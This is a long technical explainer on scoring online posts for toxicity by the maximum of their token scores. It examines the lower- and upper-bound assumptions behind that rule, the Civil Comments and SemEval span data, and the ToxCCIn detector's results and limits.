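# Scoring a post by its most toxic word: max pooling of token toxicity scores and where its assumption fails

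## Toxicity scores for words and for whole posts

Toxicity detection is the automatic scoring of online posts for abusive or uncivil language. Websites use it to pick out posts for human moderators to review, and researchers use it to measure how hostile a discussion gets. Most detectors produce one score for the whole post. Some score every word first and then reduce those scores to one. A simple way to do that is max pooling, which gives the post the score of its most toxic word. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector built on max pooling and states the assumption behind it, that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span, where a span is a run of consecutive words.

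That sounds close to obvious. Whether it is true depends partly on what the numbers measure, which is less obvious.

### What a post's label measures

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017 Jigsaw has run Perspective API, a free service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective was the standard scorer in research for years, but Jigsaw is closing it on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for the many studies whose scores nobody will be able to recompute.

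Civil Comments, the collection of posts that Xiang and colleagues used for training and for most of their tests, uses the same definition. It contains public comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites, through a commenting plugin of the same name. Jigsaw later had crowd workers rate each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", a procedure described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Up to ten people rated each comment, though some comments had more raters, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). The raters could not see the surrounding conversation, including the comment that a post was replying to, according to the dataset page of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

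In *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, a post's toxicity label is the share of its raters who called it toxic. The first comment in Hugging Face's copy of the dataset ends "Really great idea, well done!" and has a label of 0 because none of its four raters found it toxic. A comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots" has a label of 0.898. Most users of the data count a post as toxic if its label is at least 0.5, which makes 8% of the roughly 1.8 million comments toxic.

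The label measures the share of raters who consider a post toxic, and only indirectly how severe the post is. A remark that every rater finds a little rude gets 1.0, higher than a cruel joke that only half of them consider toxic, which gets 0.5. With four raters, the label can take only five values, and one rater changing their mind can move a post across the threshold.

The instructions given to raters also differ from the public definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions require only one of the two. A rude comment that wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion can therefore be labeled toxic even though it doesn't meet the definition.

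### One post, word by word

Here is an invented post with invented scores from an imaginary detector.

| Word | The | mayor | is | a | spineless | idiot | and | this | budget | stinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Annotators' mark | | | | | toxic | toxic | | | | |

A token is the unit that a language model reads, either a word or a piece of a word. In this post every word is one token, so the number of tokens, n, is 10. Real models often split rarer words, so "spineless" might become "spine" and "less". The token score s_i is the toxicity that the model assigns to the i-th token.

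The bottom row shows a toxic span, "spineless idiot", the run of words that annotators marked as making the post toxic. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) provides such marks for part of Civil Comments. Raters were given posts that a majority had already judged toxic and highlighted the words responsible. A character counted as toxic if most of the post's raters had highlighted it. In the training portion, the average post has 205 characters and the average toxic span has 13. Most spans are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" appear hundreds of times. In the post "Time to give the opposition weapons and overthrow this jerk", the marked span is "jerk" and doesn't include the call to arms.

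To get from scores to decisions a detector needs a threshold, the score above which it flags something. With a threshold of 0.5 the imaginary detector flags three words: "spineless", "idiot" and "stinks". Precision is the share of flagged items that really are toxic, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of toxic items that the detector flags, here 2 out of 2, or 1. F1 combines the two into one figure that is high only if both are high:

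F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves only "idiot". Precision goes up to 1, recall drops to 0.5, and F1 falls to 0.67. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, and Xiang and colleagues after them, count characters instead of words when they score span detection, but the formulas are the same.

To evaluate a detector on whole posts, we count posts. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the same share as in Civil Comments, and a detector flags 72 of those 80 and 46 of the 920 non-toxic ones. Its recall is 0.90, and its false positive rate, the share of non-toxic posts that it flags, is 5%. But 46 of the 118 posts it flags are not toxic, so its precision is only 0.61. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic posts, the same detector would have a precision of 0.95. Xiang and colleagues test on an even mix like this, and precision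 on such a test is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator of an ordinary comment section would see.

The threshold is a practical choice, and Borkan and colleagues warn that it can change results drastically. In an older version of the comment software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold was a Perspective score of 0.8. If a comment scored above that, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second attempt also did, the comment went to a moderator without appearing on the page. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it.

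A toxicity score is useful for ranking posts, but it has no fixed meaning outside the data on which it was calibrated. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so a score of 0.8 would mean that eight readers in ten would find it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Suppose 0.8 is exactly right for an even split, meaning that the odds are 4 to 1 that the post is toxic. If only 8% of posts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.35 to 1, or a probability of about 26%.

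### One vector for the post, or one score for each token

Both kinds of detector can start from the same language model. A common choice is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which converts a text into a list of vectors, one for each token. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two main versions. BERT also puts a classification token (CLS) in front of every text, and the vector for this token serves as a summary of the whole text.

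A whole-post classifier uses only the summary, the CLS vector. One final layer computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers, and the result is the post score. Training adjusts the weights and the rest of BERT until the scores match the labels. This design might also give the invented post a score of about 0.96, but the table would have no second row, because the summary combines the words' contributions and the classifier doesn't score each word separately.

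A token-level classifier applies the final layer to the vector of every token, and so gets ten scores instead of one. It then needs a pooling function, a rule that turns many token scores into one post score. Max pooling is the rule

post score = max(s_1, ..., s_n)

and for the invented post it gives max(0.02, 0.06, ..., 0.96, ..., 0.55) = 0.96. The mean, another possible rule, would give 0.24. Under max pooling the nine other scores have no effect on the result as long as they stay below 0.96, and the post crosses a threshold exactly when at least one of its tokens does.

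Unlike a banned-word list, which gives "idiot" the same score wherever it appears, this method uses token scores that depend on context. BERT computes each token's vector from the words on both sides of it, so the 0.96 is a contextual score for "idiot" in this particular sentence. In "I felt like an idiot", the same word could score much lower. A max-pooling detector's accuracy depends heavily on how well its token scores reflect the surrounding text.

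Google's *commentanalyzer api* lists two kinds of Perspective output: a summary score for the whole comment and optional scores for individual spans. Perspective can return span scores only if the underlying model can score parts of a comment.

### Pooling scores and pooling features

In older text classifiers, "max pooling" refers to something else. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) uses a network of filters, small sets of weights that slide along the sentence and produce one number for every window of three, four or five words. The network keeps only the largest number from each filter. Kim used 100 filters for each window size, which gives 300 maxima, and a further layer weighs all 300 to reach a decision. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) describes an earlier network with the same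 step. One reason for the step was that it produces a list of the same length for every sentence, however long the sentence is.

Those 300 numbers are features, not toxicity scores. One of them might measure how strongly some part of the sentence resembles a negation or a compliment. The last layer can give such a feature a negative weight, so that a strong match lowers the final score. This kind of network has no built-in assumption about how the toxicity of a sentence relates to the toxicity of its parts.

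Taking the maximum is the last step in a detector that pools scores this way, so no later layer can lower the 0.96 for "idiot" because of something elsewhere in the post. The detector has to make any such adjustment earlier, when it scores the token.

### Why anyone wants a score for each word

The main reason to accept that restriction is that people have to act on the flags. Where there are too many posts to read, moderators may see only the flagged ones, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues argue that highlighting the responsible words would help them find the objectionable part faster and approve or reject the flag more easily. The gain should be largest on long posts. Xiang and colleagues also consider the users whose posts are flagged. Platforms often let these users dispute an automatic flag, and to do so they need to know what it was for. The Coral software invited commenters to rewrite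 a comment that "may be toxic", but a score alone doesn't show them which word to change.

One way to get highlights from a whole-post classifier is to delete words one at a time and measure how far the score drops. Another is to look at the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on each of the others, although Xiang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether these weights are meaningful explanations. Max pooling needs no second procedure because the word to highlight is the one that set the post's score. If a moderator sees "idiot" highlighted with a score of 0.96, that score is what caused the flag.

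That number still depends on the surrounding words. "Idiot" may get 0.96 partly because "The mayor is" comes before it, but the highlight would leave those three words unmarked.

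## The assumption, and the second premise that max pooling adds

Xiang and colleagues use a threshold to argue for their assumption that a post is "at least as toxic as its most toxic span". If some word or phrase in a post is more toxic than the threshold, then the whole post must be above the threshold too and should count as toxic. The argument doesn't depend on where the threshold is, so it amounts to an inequality:

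toxicity of the post ≥ toxicity of its most toxic span

The model's formula, however, sets the post score equal to the highest token score. For the invented post about the mayor, whose worst word scores 0.96, the difference hardly matters, because the inequality already limits the post's score to between 0.96 and 1. But if a post's highest token score is 0.05, the inequality allows any score from 0.05 to 1, so it doesn't justify clearing the post. Max pooling scores the post 0.05 and clears it, which requires a second premise, that a post is no more toxic than its most toxic span. Xiang and colleagues state the lower-bound premise but not this upper-bound one.

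They do admit that sarcasm and metaphor can make a post toxic without any clearly identifiable toxic span. But such a post is more toxic than its worst phrase, which "at least as toxic" allows, so it is an exception to the upper-bound premise. A post would contradict the assumption as they word it if it were milder than its worst phrase, for example because it quotes an insult to object to it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues mention both possibilities in their overview of the SemEval task: a toxic post may have no toxic span, and a non-toxic post may contain spans that count as toxic in other posts.

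| Premise | It fails when | Max pooling then | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: post ≥ worst span | the post is milder than its worst phrase | flags a harmless post | false positive |
| Upper bound: post ≤ worst span | the post is more toxic than any phrase in it | clears a toxic post | false negative |

The table assumes that the token scores are right and that the threshold lies between the toxicity of the post and that of its worst span. If the post's true score is 0.6 and its worst span's is 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still correctly flags the post, although it would put the post too high in a ranked list.

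### Key chains, molecules and posts

Machine learning researchers have worked with this pair of premises since the 1990s. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) describes a locksmith who has to work out what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over their key chains, and the locksmith knows only that every chain has a working key somewhere on it. The paper's practical problem was predicting whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and it smells of musk if at least one of them fits a certain binding site. The data have a label for each molecule but none for its individual shapes.

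In the terminology that came out of this work, the molecule is a bag and its shapes are instances. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If the labels are 0 and 1, the bag's label is the maximum of its instances' labels, which is how Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) write it in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. *Not-so-supervised* (2018), a survey of medical image analysis, describes the same assumption as the most positive instance deciding the label, which is very close to "most toxic span". If we replace the bag with a post and the instances with tokens, the "if" half is the lower-bound premise and the "only if" half is the upper-bound premise.

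The two halves justify different inferences from the training labels. If a molecule is inactive, none of its shapes bind. Likewise, the lower-bound premise implies that every token of a non-toxic post is harmless. If a molecule is active, at least one shape binds, though the label doesn't identify which. The upper-bound premise supports the corresponding inference that a toxic post contains at least one toxic token. When either premise fails, training shifts token scores in a predictable wrong direction. A harmless post that quotes "idiot" lowers that word's score, and a post that is toxic through sarcasm, with no toxic words, raises the score of some innocent word.

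For molecules, a physical mechanism supports both halves. A shape that binds does so regardless of the other shapes the molecule can take. The words in a post, however, depend on one another and come in an order, whereas Ilse and colleagues assume that instances are independent and unordered.

Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, warn that the standard assumption may not hold when the instances are parts of a larger object, such as passages of a document. In their example, a picture of a beach has both sand and water, but deserts also have sand and oceans also have water, so no single part of the picture makes it a beach. This breaks the "only if" half of the assumption. A traffic jam, an example from the survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), can break the "if" half, because each car is a positive instance but one car on a road isn't a jam. Posts might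 break either half, since two harmless phrases can be insulting together, and readers may forgive one mild jab but not ten.

### Rei and Søgaard's training rule

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, apply the same logic to the words of a sentence. They wanted a network to pick out the words that make a sentence uncertain, ungrammatical, or positive or negative in tone, using only labels for whole sentences. Their network gives every word a weight a_i between 0 and 1 and bases its prediction for the sentence on a weighted average of the words' vectors. To make the weights behave like labels for the words, they add a penalty for each training sentence:

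penalty = (max(a_1, ..., a_n) − y)²

where y is the sentence's label, 0 or 1. If the highest weight in a sentence is 0.4, the penalty is 0.16 for a negative sentence and 0.36 for a positive one.

Rei and Søgaard reason that positive words occur only in positive sentences. This lower-bound premise justifies the penalty on negative sentences. The penalty on positive sentences that have no high-scoring word also needs the upper-bound premise, which they don't state. Three years later, Xiang and colleagues also rely on both premises but state only one.

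They rely on the rule much less, though. The penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in training, and the model doesn't use the maximum to predict the sentence's label, so a sentence can still come out positive when none of its words has a high weight. That can't happen in Xiang and colleagues' model, because the maximum is the post score.

Rei and Søgaard tested uncertainty, grammatical errors and sentiment, but not toxicity. On uncertain sentences, their network reached an F1 of 73.3 (out of 100) at finding the responsible words, compared with 79.1 for a network trained on word labels. For negative phrases in tweets, the figures were 19.2 and 37.0. The premises suit the uncertainty task well, since a sentence's uncertainty usually comes from cue words such as "may". Tweets are messier, because a negative tweet can contain positive phrases and vice versa. That probably explains part of the gap,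 but finding sentiment words is also harder, as the low score of the network trained on word labels shows. Toxicity seems to fall in between, because a plain insult works much like "may", while a quoted insult is more like a positive phrase in a negative tweet.

One can assume that words make sentences toxic without taking a maximum. Dale, Markov and colleagues (2021), in *SkoltechNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, start from the intuition that certain offensive words make the whole sentence toxic, but they compute the sentence's score from an average over its words.

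### What counts as a span, and what its score measures

Whether the two premises are true depends on how we read "span" and "toxic". Xiang and colleagues make their argument about words and phrases, but their formula takes the maximum over single tokens, and they test on annotated spans that range from one token to several sentences.

If a span can have any length, the whole post counts as a span, so no post can be more toxic than its most toxic span. The upper-bound premise is then trivially true, even for sarcasm, but useless, because the highlight for a sarcastic post would be the entire post. The SemEval instructions rule this reading out, because annotators who thought the whole comment should be marked had to tick a box and highlight nothing. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, still found 34 posts out of about 11,000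 that were marked in full, 14 of which were one word long.

The upper-bound premise is a strong claim if a span is a single token. The SemEval data includes the multi-word span "mentally ill," and neither word is an insult by itself. A token-level detector can flag the phrase only if its score for "ill" depends on the word before it.

The meaning of the score matters just as much. If it measures severity, both premises are claims about how readers react, and they have to be checked case by case. For instance, the upper-bound premise would mean that a post with ten mild insults is no worse than a post with one.

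Suppose instead that s_i is the probability that token i is toxic, and that a post is toxic whenever at least one of its tokens is. The lower-bound premise then follows, because the probability that at least one token is toxic is never smaller than the probability that any particular token is. The upper-bound premise usually fails. For example, if a post has two tokens that are each independently toxic with probability 0.5, the post is toxic with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but the maximum token score is 0.5.

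The calculation that gives 0.75 is called noisy-or. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, consider it the more principled rule in theory if the instances are independent. Neighbouring moments in their sound recordings aren't independent, and neither are neighbouring words in a post. If we doubt both words only because the writer may be joking, the words are either both toxic or both harmless, and 0.5 is the right answer. So under this reading the maximum is correct when the same doubt applies to all the words, and too low otherwise.

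Finally, the score can be the share of raters who call the post toxic, as in Civil Comments. Say two of four raters object only to "spineless" and the other two object only to "stinks". All four call the post toxic, so its label is 1, but only half object to each word, so the maximum is 0.5. The upper-bound premise fails here even though the toxicity is explicit. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues score each character by the share of raters who highlighted it, so the premise can fail in the same way in their data.

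The lower-bound premise holds under this reading if everyone who finds a toxic word in a post also calls the post toxic, and if the same people judge the words and the post. In practice, different people often judge the two. When five new annotators read 87 posts that at least half of the original raters had considered toxic, a majority of the five considered only 51 of them toxic. Some apparent violations of either premise may therefore result only from a change of raters.

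### How much context a token score may use

A more basic objection to the lower-bound premise is that it's either trivial or false. If a token's score takes the whole post into account, "idiot" can count as toxic only where it makes the post toxic, so the premise is true by construction. If the score ignores context, every harmless post containing "idiot" is a counterexample.

The part about ignoring context is correct. If each word has one fixed score, the premise holds only if that score is no higher than the toxicity of the mildest post containing the word. Nearly every insult appears in some harmless post, so nearly every insult would need a score close to 0, and the detector would flag almost nothing. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues also tested a plain look-up, which marks any word that was inside a toxic span in the training data. It reached an F1 of 41.0 at finding toxic spans,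 against 63.0 for the best model that reads context. The data made the task easier for the look-up, because the original raters had considered every post in it toxic.

The objection is also right that the premise is true by definition in the SemEval data. A toxic span in that data is one that makes its post toxic, and the annotators worked only on toxic posts, so a harmless post can't have one. Xiang and colleagues follow the same convention when they test span detection, treating all posts with labels below 0.1 as having no toxic spans. Since they assume the premise in this test, their span scores are not evidence for it.

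Full use of context can also make the upper-bound premise empty. A model like BERT can put information about the whole text into the vector of any token, so a comma could get the score for the entire post. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) found something like this in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* when they applied Rei and Søgaard's method, including the penalty, to a relative of BERT. In a passage about immune cells, where "may" and "seems" expressed the uncertainty, the model gave every word and the comma a score of 0.99. On that dataset it reached an F1 of 86.3 for whole sentences but 8.5 for words, so the highest score was a good guide to the sentence, but the scores did not reliably show which words expressed uncertainty. Squaring the weights to exaggerate the differences between them raised the F1 for words to 67.3.

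The assumption is empty unless the token scores are checked against human judgments. If "idiot" has to score high in posts where people mark it and low in posts where they consider it harmless, we can measure how often a model fails. When a token's score can depend on the whole post, the assumption is better understood as a rule for building the detector than as a claim about language. The detector may flag a post only if some token scores high, and the open question is how well it uses the surrounding text to score that token.

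Between the two extremes, the premise does make a claim about language. A detector that scores each sentence separately and takes the maximum relies on the assumption that the rest of the post cannot make a toxic sentence harmless. This is often true, but it fails when the next sentence is, for example, "That's what he called me."

### What the maximum ignores

Some properties of max pooling follow from the formula alone, as long as we treat the token scores as fixed.

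The order of the words has no effect on the score, so the post about the mayor would still get 0.96 if its words were rearranged. The number of toxic words has no effect either. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves more generally that when a network pools a list of features by taking the maximum, the result can show which different elements are present but counts repeated elements as one. When each token has only a single score, the maximum keeps even less, just the highest score. A post with one word at 0.96 gets the same score as a post that also has fifty words at 0.95.

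Max pooling ignores every token score below the highest. *PointNet* (2016) describes the same effect in a network that recognises 3D shapes from sets of points. A small set of critical points determines the pooled output, and removing other points doesn't change it. In a max-pooling toxicity detector, the critical set is the highest-scoring token, or several tokens if they tie.

Adding text can never lower the post score, because

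max(s_1, ..., s_n, s_(n+1)) ≥ max(s_1, ..., s_n)

whatever the new token's score is. This protects against padding. If someone adds ten harmless words with scores of 0.02 to the post about the mayor, the mean falls from 0.24 to 0.13 while the maximum stays at 0.96. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, value the standard assumption partly for this reason, since attackers have got malware past commercial antivirus programs by adding inconsequential content to it. The price is that an apology or a disclaimer can't lower the score either, and that every extra word is another chance for a wrong score to cross the threshold.

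With contextual scores, adding a word can lower the post score, because the new word can change the scores of the words already there. Xiang and colleagues give an example, though they don't draw this conclusion from it. Their model wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man", with "brown" as the top word at 0.527. When they removed "never", the score of "brown", and so of the sentence, rose to 0.762. Adding "never" to the shorter sentence therefore lowers the post score by 0.235. The inequality still holds for any one list of scores, but the two sentences have different lists.

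A contextual model can take a denial or an apology into account, but for the same reason it loses the guarantee against padding. Raff and Holt show how this can go wrong in other models. Using artificial datasets with a misleading shortcut, they found that five popular multiple-instance networks could learn to call a bag positive unless it contained a particular harmless instance. The older mi-Net, which scores each instance separately and then takes the maximum, passed their test of the standard assumption. A max-pooling detector built on BERT also takes the maximum, but it doesn't score its tokens separately. It could learn to lower an insult's score whenever a friendly phrase appears elsewhere in the post, even if the phrase doesn't make the insult milder.

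## The 2021 model built on the assumption

Xiang and colleagues presented their detector in April 2021, at a workshop on sentiment analysis. Larger and better-trained models have since outperformed it. This section still describes it in detail because the assumption comes from their paper, and because their experiments show closely how a detector behaves when the highest token score alone determines a post's score.

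### From token vectors to a post score

The detector can run on BERT or on ELECTRA, a model of similar design that learned from a different exercise, spotting words that another network had swapped into a text. Either one turns a post of n tokens into a table H with n rows, each row a vector of 768 numbers. Xiang and colleagues multiply every row by the same column of 768 weights, W:

s = H · W

This gives the token scores s_1 to s_n, and the post's score is the largest of them. The final layer applies the same weights to every token, so it can score "idiot" differently in two posts only if BERT produces a different vector for the word in each.

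Training keeps the scores between 0 and 1 by penalising distance from labels of 0 or 1, although the formula doesn't limit them to that range. Xiang and colleagues think this penalty also makes the model's token scores more extreme than those of simpler models.

The model reads only the first 256 tokens of a post, so any text after that doesn't affect the score. A more recent study of peer review comments, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), splits long texts into overlapping windows of 510 tokens, scores each window with a BERT-type classifier and gives the comment the highest window score. It therefore takes the maximum over windows rather than single tokens.

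### Training on posts and on spans

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up two kinds of error:

loss = λ × post error + (1 − λ) × span error

The post error is the squared difference between the highest token score and the post's label. The span error compares each token's score with that token's label, which is 1 inside a marked span and 0 outside. Xiang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives both errors equal weight.

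For the invented post about the mayor, the post error is only (0.96 − 1)² = 0.0016. The span error, averaged over the ten tokens, is 0.046, mostly because of two words. "Stinks" scored 0.55 although no annotator marked it, and "spineless" scored only 0.62 although annotators marked it. The loss is therefore about 0.024.

The two errors teach the model different things. The post error depends on "idiot" alone, so it can't correct the other nine scores, and in a harmless post it pushes down only the highest-scoring word. The span error supplies a target for every word. Most training posts had no span labels, so for those the model learned from the post error only, and Xiang and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of update to keep them in balance. (If annotators called a post toxic but marked no span, the two errors conflict.)

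### The 30,000 test and training posts

On a random sample of comments, a detector could do well by memorising insults. Xiang and colleagues built a collection from Civil Comments that makes this harder. They began with 7,000 posts that more than 80% of raters had called toxic and 7,000 that fewer than 10% had. They then listed the 62 terms that annotators had marked at least 20 times in the SemEval span data. The most frequently marked was "stupid", with 1,085 marks, and the list also includes "ridiculous", "damn" and "racist". They added 8,000 posts that contained a listed term but that only 10% to 30% of raters had called toxic. In one of these, the commenter advises readers not to "take the bait of the troll". They also added 8,000 highly toxic posts to keep the two classes equal in size.

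The 8,000 difficult posts test whether a max-pooling detector can avoid flagging a post that contains a word that is usually an insult. Many of these posts may still be mildly rude, because a label between 0.1 and 0.3 means that some raters objected. The collection also has no posts with labels between 0.3 and 0.8, so it doesn't test any model on posts that split the raters evenly.

Xiang and colleagues trained the model on 14,000 of the posts and tested it on the other 16,000, about half of which were toxic. For a later experiment, they drew a balanced set of 8,000 test posts, in which every harmless post had a label below 0.1. So at least 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 harmless test posts must have been easy to classify.

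### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Xiang and colleagues compared three ways of training BERT and ELECTRA, along with logistic regression, an older method that adds up fixed weights for each word and word pair. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for finding toxic posts and for finding harmless posts. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's recall figures.

| Model | Labels used in training | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts missed |
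|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | posts | 0.826 | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| BERT, CLS vector | posts | 0.813 | 32.6% | 4.0% |
| ELECTRA, CLS vector | posts | 0.787 | 38.3% | 3.1% |
| BERT, maximum | spans | 0.814 | 22.9% | 14.3% |
| ELECTRA, maximum | spans | 0.809 | 28.4% | 9.4% |
| BERT, maximum | posts and spans | 0.891 | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| ELECTRA, maximum | posts and spans | 0.893 | 12.0% | 9.3% |

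The joint models, trained on both kinds of label, have the highest macro-F1 by a wide margin, but the whole gain comes from harmless posts. Compared with the whole-post classifier, the joint BERT model flagged far fewer harmless posts but missed more than twice as many toxic ones.

This pattern is somewhat surprising because max pooling cannot discount an insult after scoring it. The joint model evidently often gave insults in harmless posts low scores in the first place, which is the best evidence in the paper that contextual scores can protect the lower-bound premise. The protection is partial, since a rate of 12.1% on about 8,000 harmless posts means roughly 970 wrong flags. If all of them fell on the difficult posts, of which the test set had at most 4,000, the model flagged at least 24% of those.

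The extra misses are what we'd expect if the upper-bound premise sometimes fails, but the choice of threshold could also explain at least part of the trade of fewer false alarms for more misses. The errors of the whole-post classifiers are very lopsided, which suggests that their threshold was too low for this test set. With a higher threshold, they would have flagged fewer harmless posts and missed more toxic ones, as the joint models did. Xiang and colleagues report results at only one threshold and no measure of how well each model ranks posts, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.078 gap between the two BERT models would remain at a better threshold. The baseline may also have been weak, because logistic regression, which can't read context beyond word pairs, surprisingly beat both whole-post classifiers on a test designed to penalize reliance on single words.

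Of the paper's experiments, the models trained only on spans come closest to testing the pooling rule itself. Their training data consisted entirely of toxic posts, and they learned only which words annotators had marked. Taking the maximum was the only step that turned their token scores into decisions about whole posts. The BERT version still matched the whole-post classifier, 0.814 to 0.813, so the rule does reasonably well here.

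Xiang and colleagues also found that many of the joint BERT model's false positives came from negative adjectives such as "lazy" and "incompetent". Disguised insults such as "I.d.i.o.t.s" caused some of the misses. Other supposed misses look more like labeling errors, such as a comment that praises someone's writing and tells them to ignore the trolls.

### A second dataset

To test whether the joint models work on another kind of text, Xiang and colleagues ran them on tweets without further training. The tweets came from OLID, a dataset described in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) collected it by searching Twitter for keywords that often occur in offensive messages. The test set has 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive. Both joint models reached a macro-F1 of 0.77.

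Xiang and colleagues compare this with three systems trained on OLID itself: a simple word-based classifier at 0.69, a recurrent network at 0.75 and a fine-tuned BERT at 0.83. They conclude that their models outperform some leading systems. The first two figures come from Zampieri and colleagues, who also tested a convolutional network and got 0.80. The comparison omits that one. (It follows Kim's design from 2014, which pools features.)

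A score of 0.77 without any training on tweets is still respectable, but we can't tell whether max pooling helped, because Xiang and colleagues give no OLID result for their own whole-post classifiers. OLID's labels also suit a detector that looks for a single bad word. Zampieri and colleagues count any tweet with profanity as offensive, even if it insults nobody, and their example of an untargeted offence is a tweet that swears about a terrible experience. For swear words, the lower-bound premise is therefore part of the label's definition, a rule that Civil Comments' raters didn't have.

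### What the comparisons can't separate

The first research question in the paper is whether the assumption affects accuracy, and Xiang and colleagues answer that it improves it. The experiments don't establish this. The joint models differ from the whole-post classifiers in three ways at once. They take the maximum of token scores instead of using the CLS vector, they train with squared error instead of cross-entropy (another standard loss), and they learn from span labels that the whole-post classifiers never get. Leaving the loss aside, the BERT results fill only half of the table that we'd want:

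| | Post labels only | Post and span labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLS vector | 0.813 | not tested |
| Maximum token score | not tested | 0.891 |

If the top right cell were also about 0.89, the span labels would account for the accuracy and max pooling would add nothing to it. If the bottom left cell were about 0.89, the span labels would be unnecessary, and people who can't afford to collect them could reach the same accuracy.

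There are some hints about both cells. *Classification of social media Toxic comments using Machine learning models* (2023) summarises a later system that learns to classify comments and find toxic spans at the same time, with a separate layer for the spans. Learning both tasks improved classification over single-task models by 4% on one dataset and 2% on another. This suggests span labels can help a classifier even when it gets from tokens to spans in a different way, although these gains are smaller than the one in Xiang and colleagues' table.

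When a model is trained only on post labels, its highlighting is more likely to suffer than its post classification, as happened in Bujel and colleagues' experiments. The post error is low as soon as any token in a toxic post scores high, whether or not that token makes the post toxic.

The test bed was unlikely to reveal problems with sarcasm and metaphor, although Xiang and colleagues say their results show that these don't hinder the model. They selected harmless posts that contained insults but didn't specifically select toxic posts that lacked them. They also required a label above 0.8, and veiled insults probably reach that level of agreement less often than open ones. Later in the paper, they observe that the joint model explains implicitly toxic posts poorly, with "wow you're un-smart" as an example.

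### How well the highlights match people's marks

Xiang and colleagues checked the highlighted words against the SemEval annotations on 8,000 test posts, half toxic and half harmless. Training the models jointly to classify posts and find toxic spans, rather than on spans alone, lowered span F1 only slightly, from 0.792 to 0.784 with BERT and from 0.798 to 0.789 with ELECTRA.

The absolute scores look better than they are. Under the SemEval scoring rule, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe, a post in which annotators marked no toxic span earns 1 if the model also marks nothing and 0 otherwise. A model that never marks anything would therefore score about 0.5 on a test set split evenly between toxic and harmless posts. The joint BERT model scored 0.784. If it left every harmless post unmarked, it averaged only about 0.57 on the toxic ones, and if it wrongly marked a tenth of the harmless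 posts, it averaged about 0.67. The winning SemEval team scored 0.708 on toxic posts only, so 0.784 doesn't mean that the joint model was better.

Logistic regression scored 0.120, mostly because of how Xiang and colleagues extracted its highlights. They highlighted every word that pushed the score towards toxic, however slightly, so harmless posts nearly always had something highlighted. One SemEval team instead used a tool called LIME to estimate each word's influence on a logistic regression classifier, and highlighted only words above a threshold. This method scored 0.589 on toxic posts, according to Pavlopoulos and colleagues.

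Newer span detectors often add a layer that labels neighbouring tokens jointly, so that a phrase is marked as one unit. *MUTEX* (2026) does this for Urdu, in a dataset where dense toxic spans average 7.5 tokens. In spans that long, the highest-scoring token is only a small part of what annotators marked.

### The user study

Xiang and colleagues argue that matching annotators' marks isn't enough to show that an explanation is good, so they also asked people directly. For each of 400 toxic comments and 237 offensive tweets, they listed the three words that the joint BERT model scored highest and the three that logistic regression scored highest. Annotators chose the better list without knowing which model had produced it. The annotators agreed in 78% of cases, and the results cover only those cases.

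The annotators preferred the joint model's words in 53.7% of cases and logistic regression's in 24.0%, and had no preference in 22.3%. On tweets, 39.6% of the comparisons were ties, but when the annotators had a preference, they favoured the joint model by about the same ratio, 2.2 to 1.

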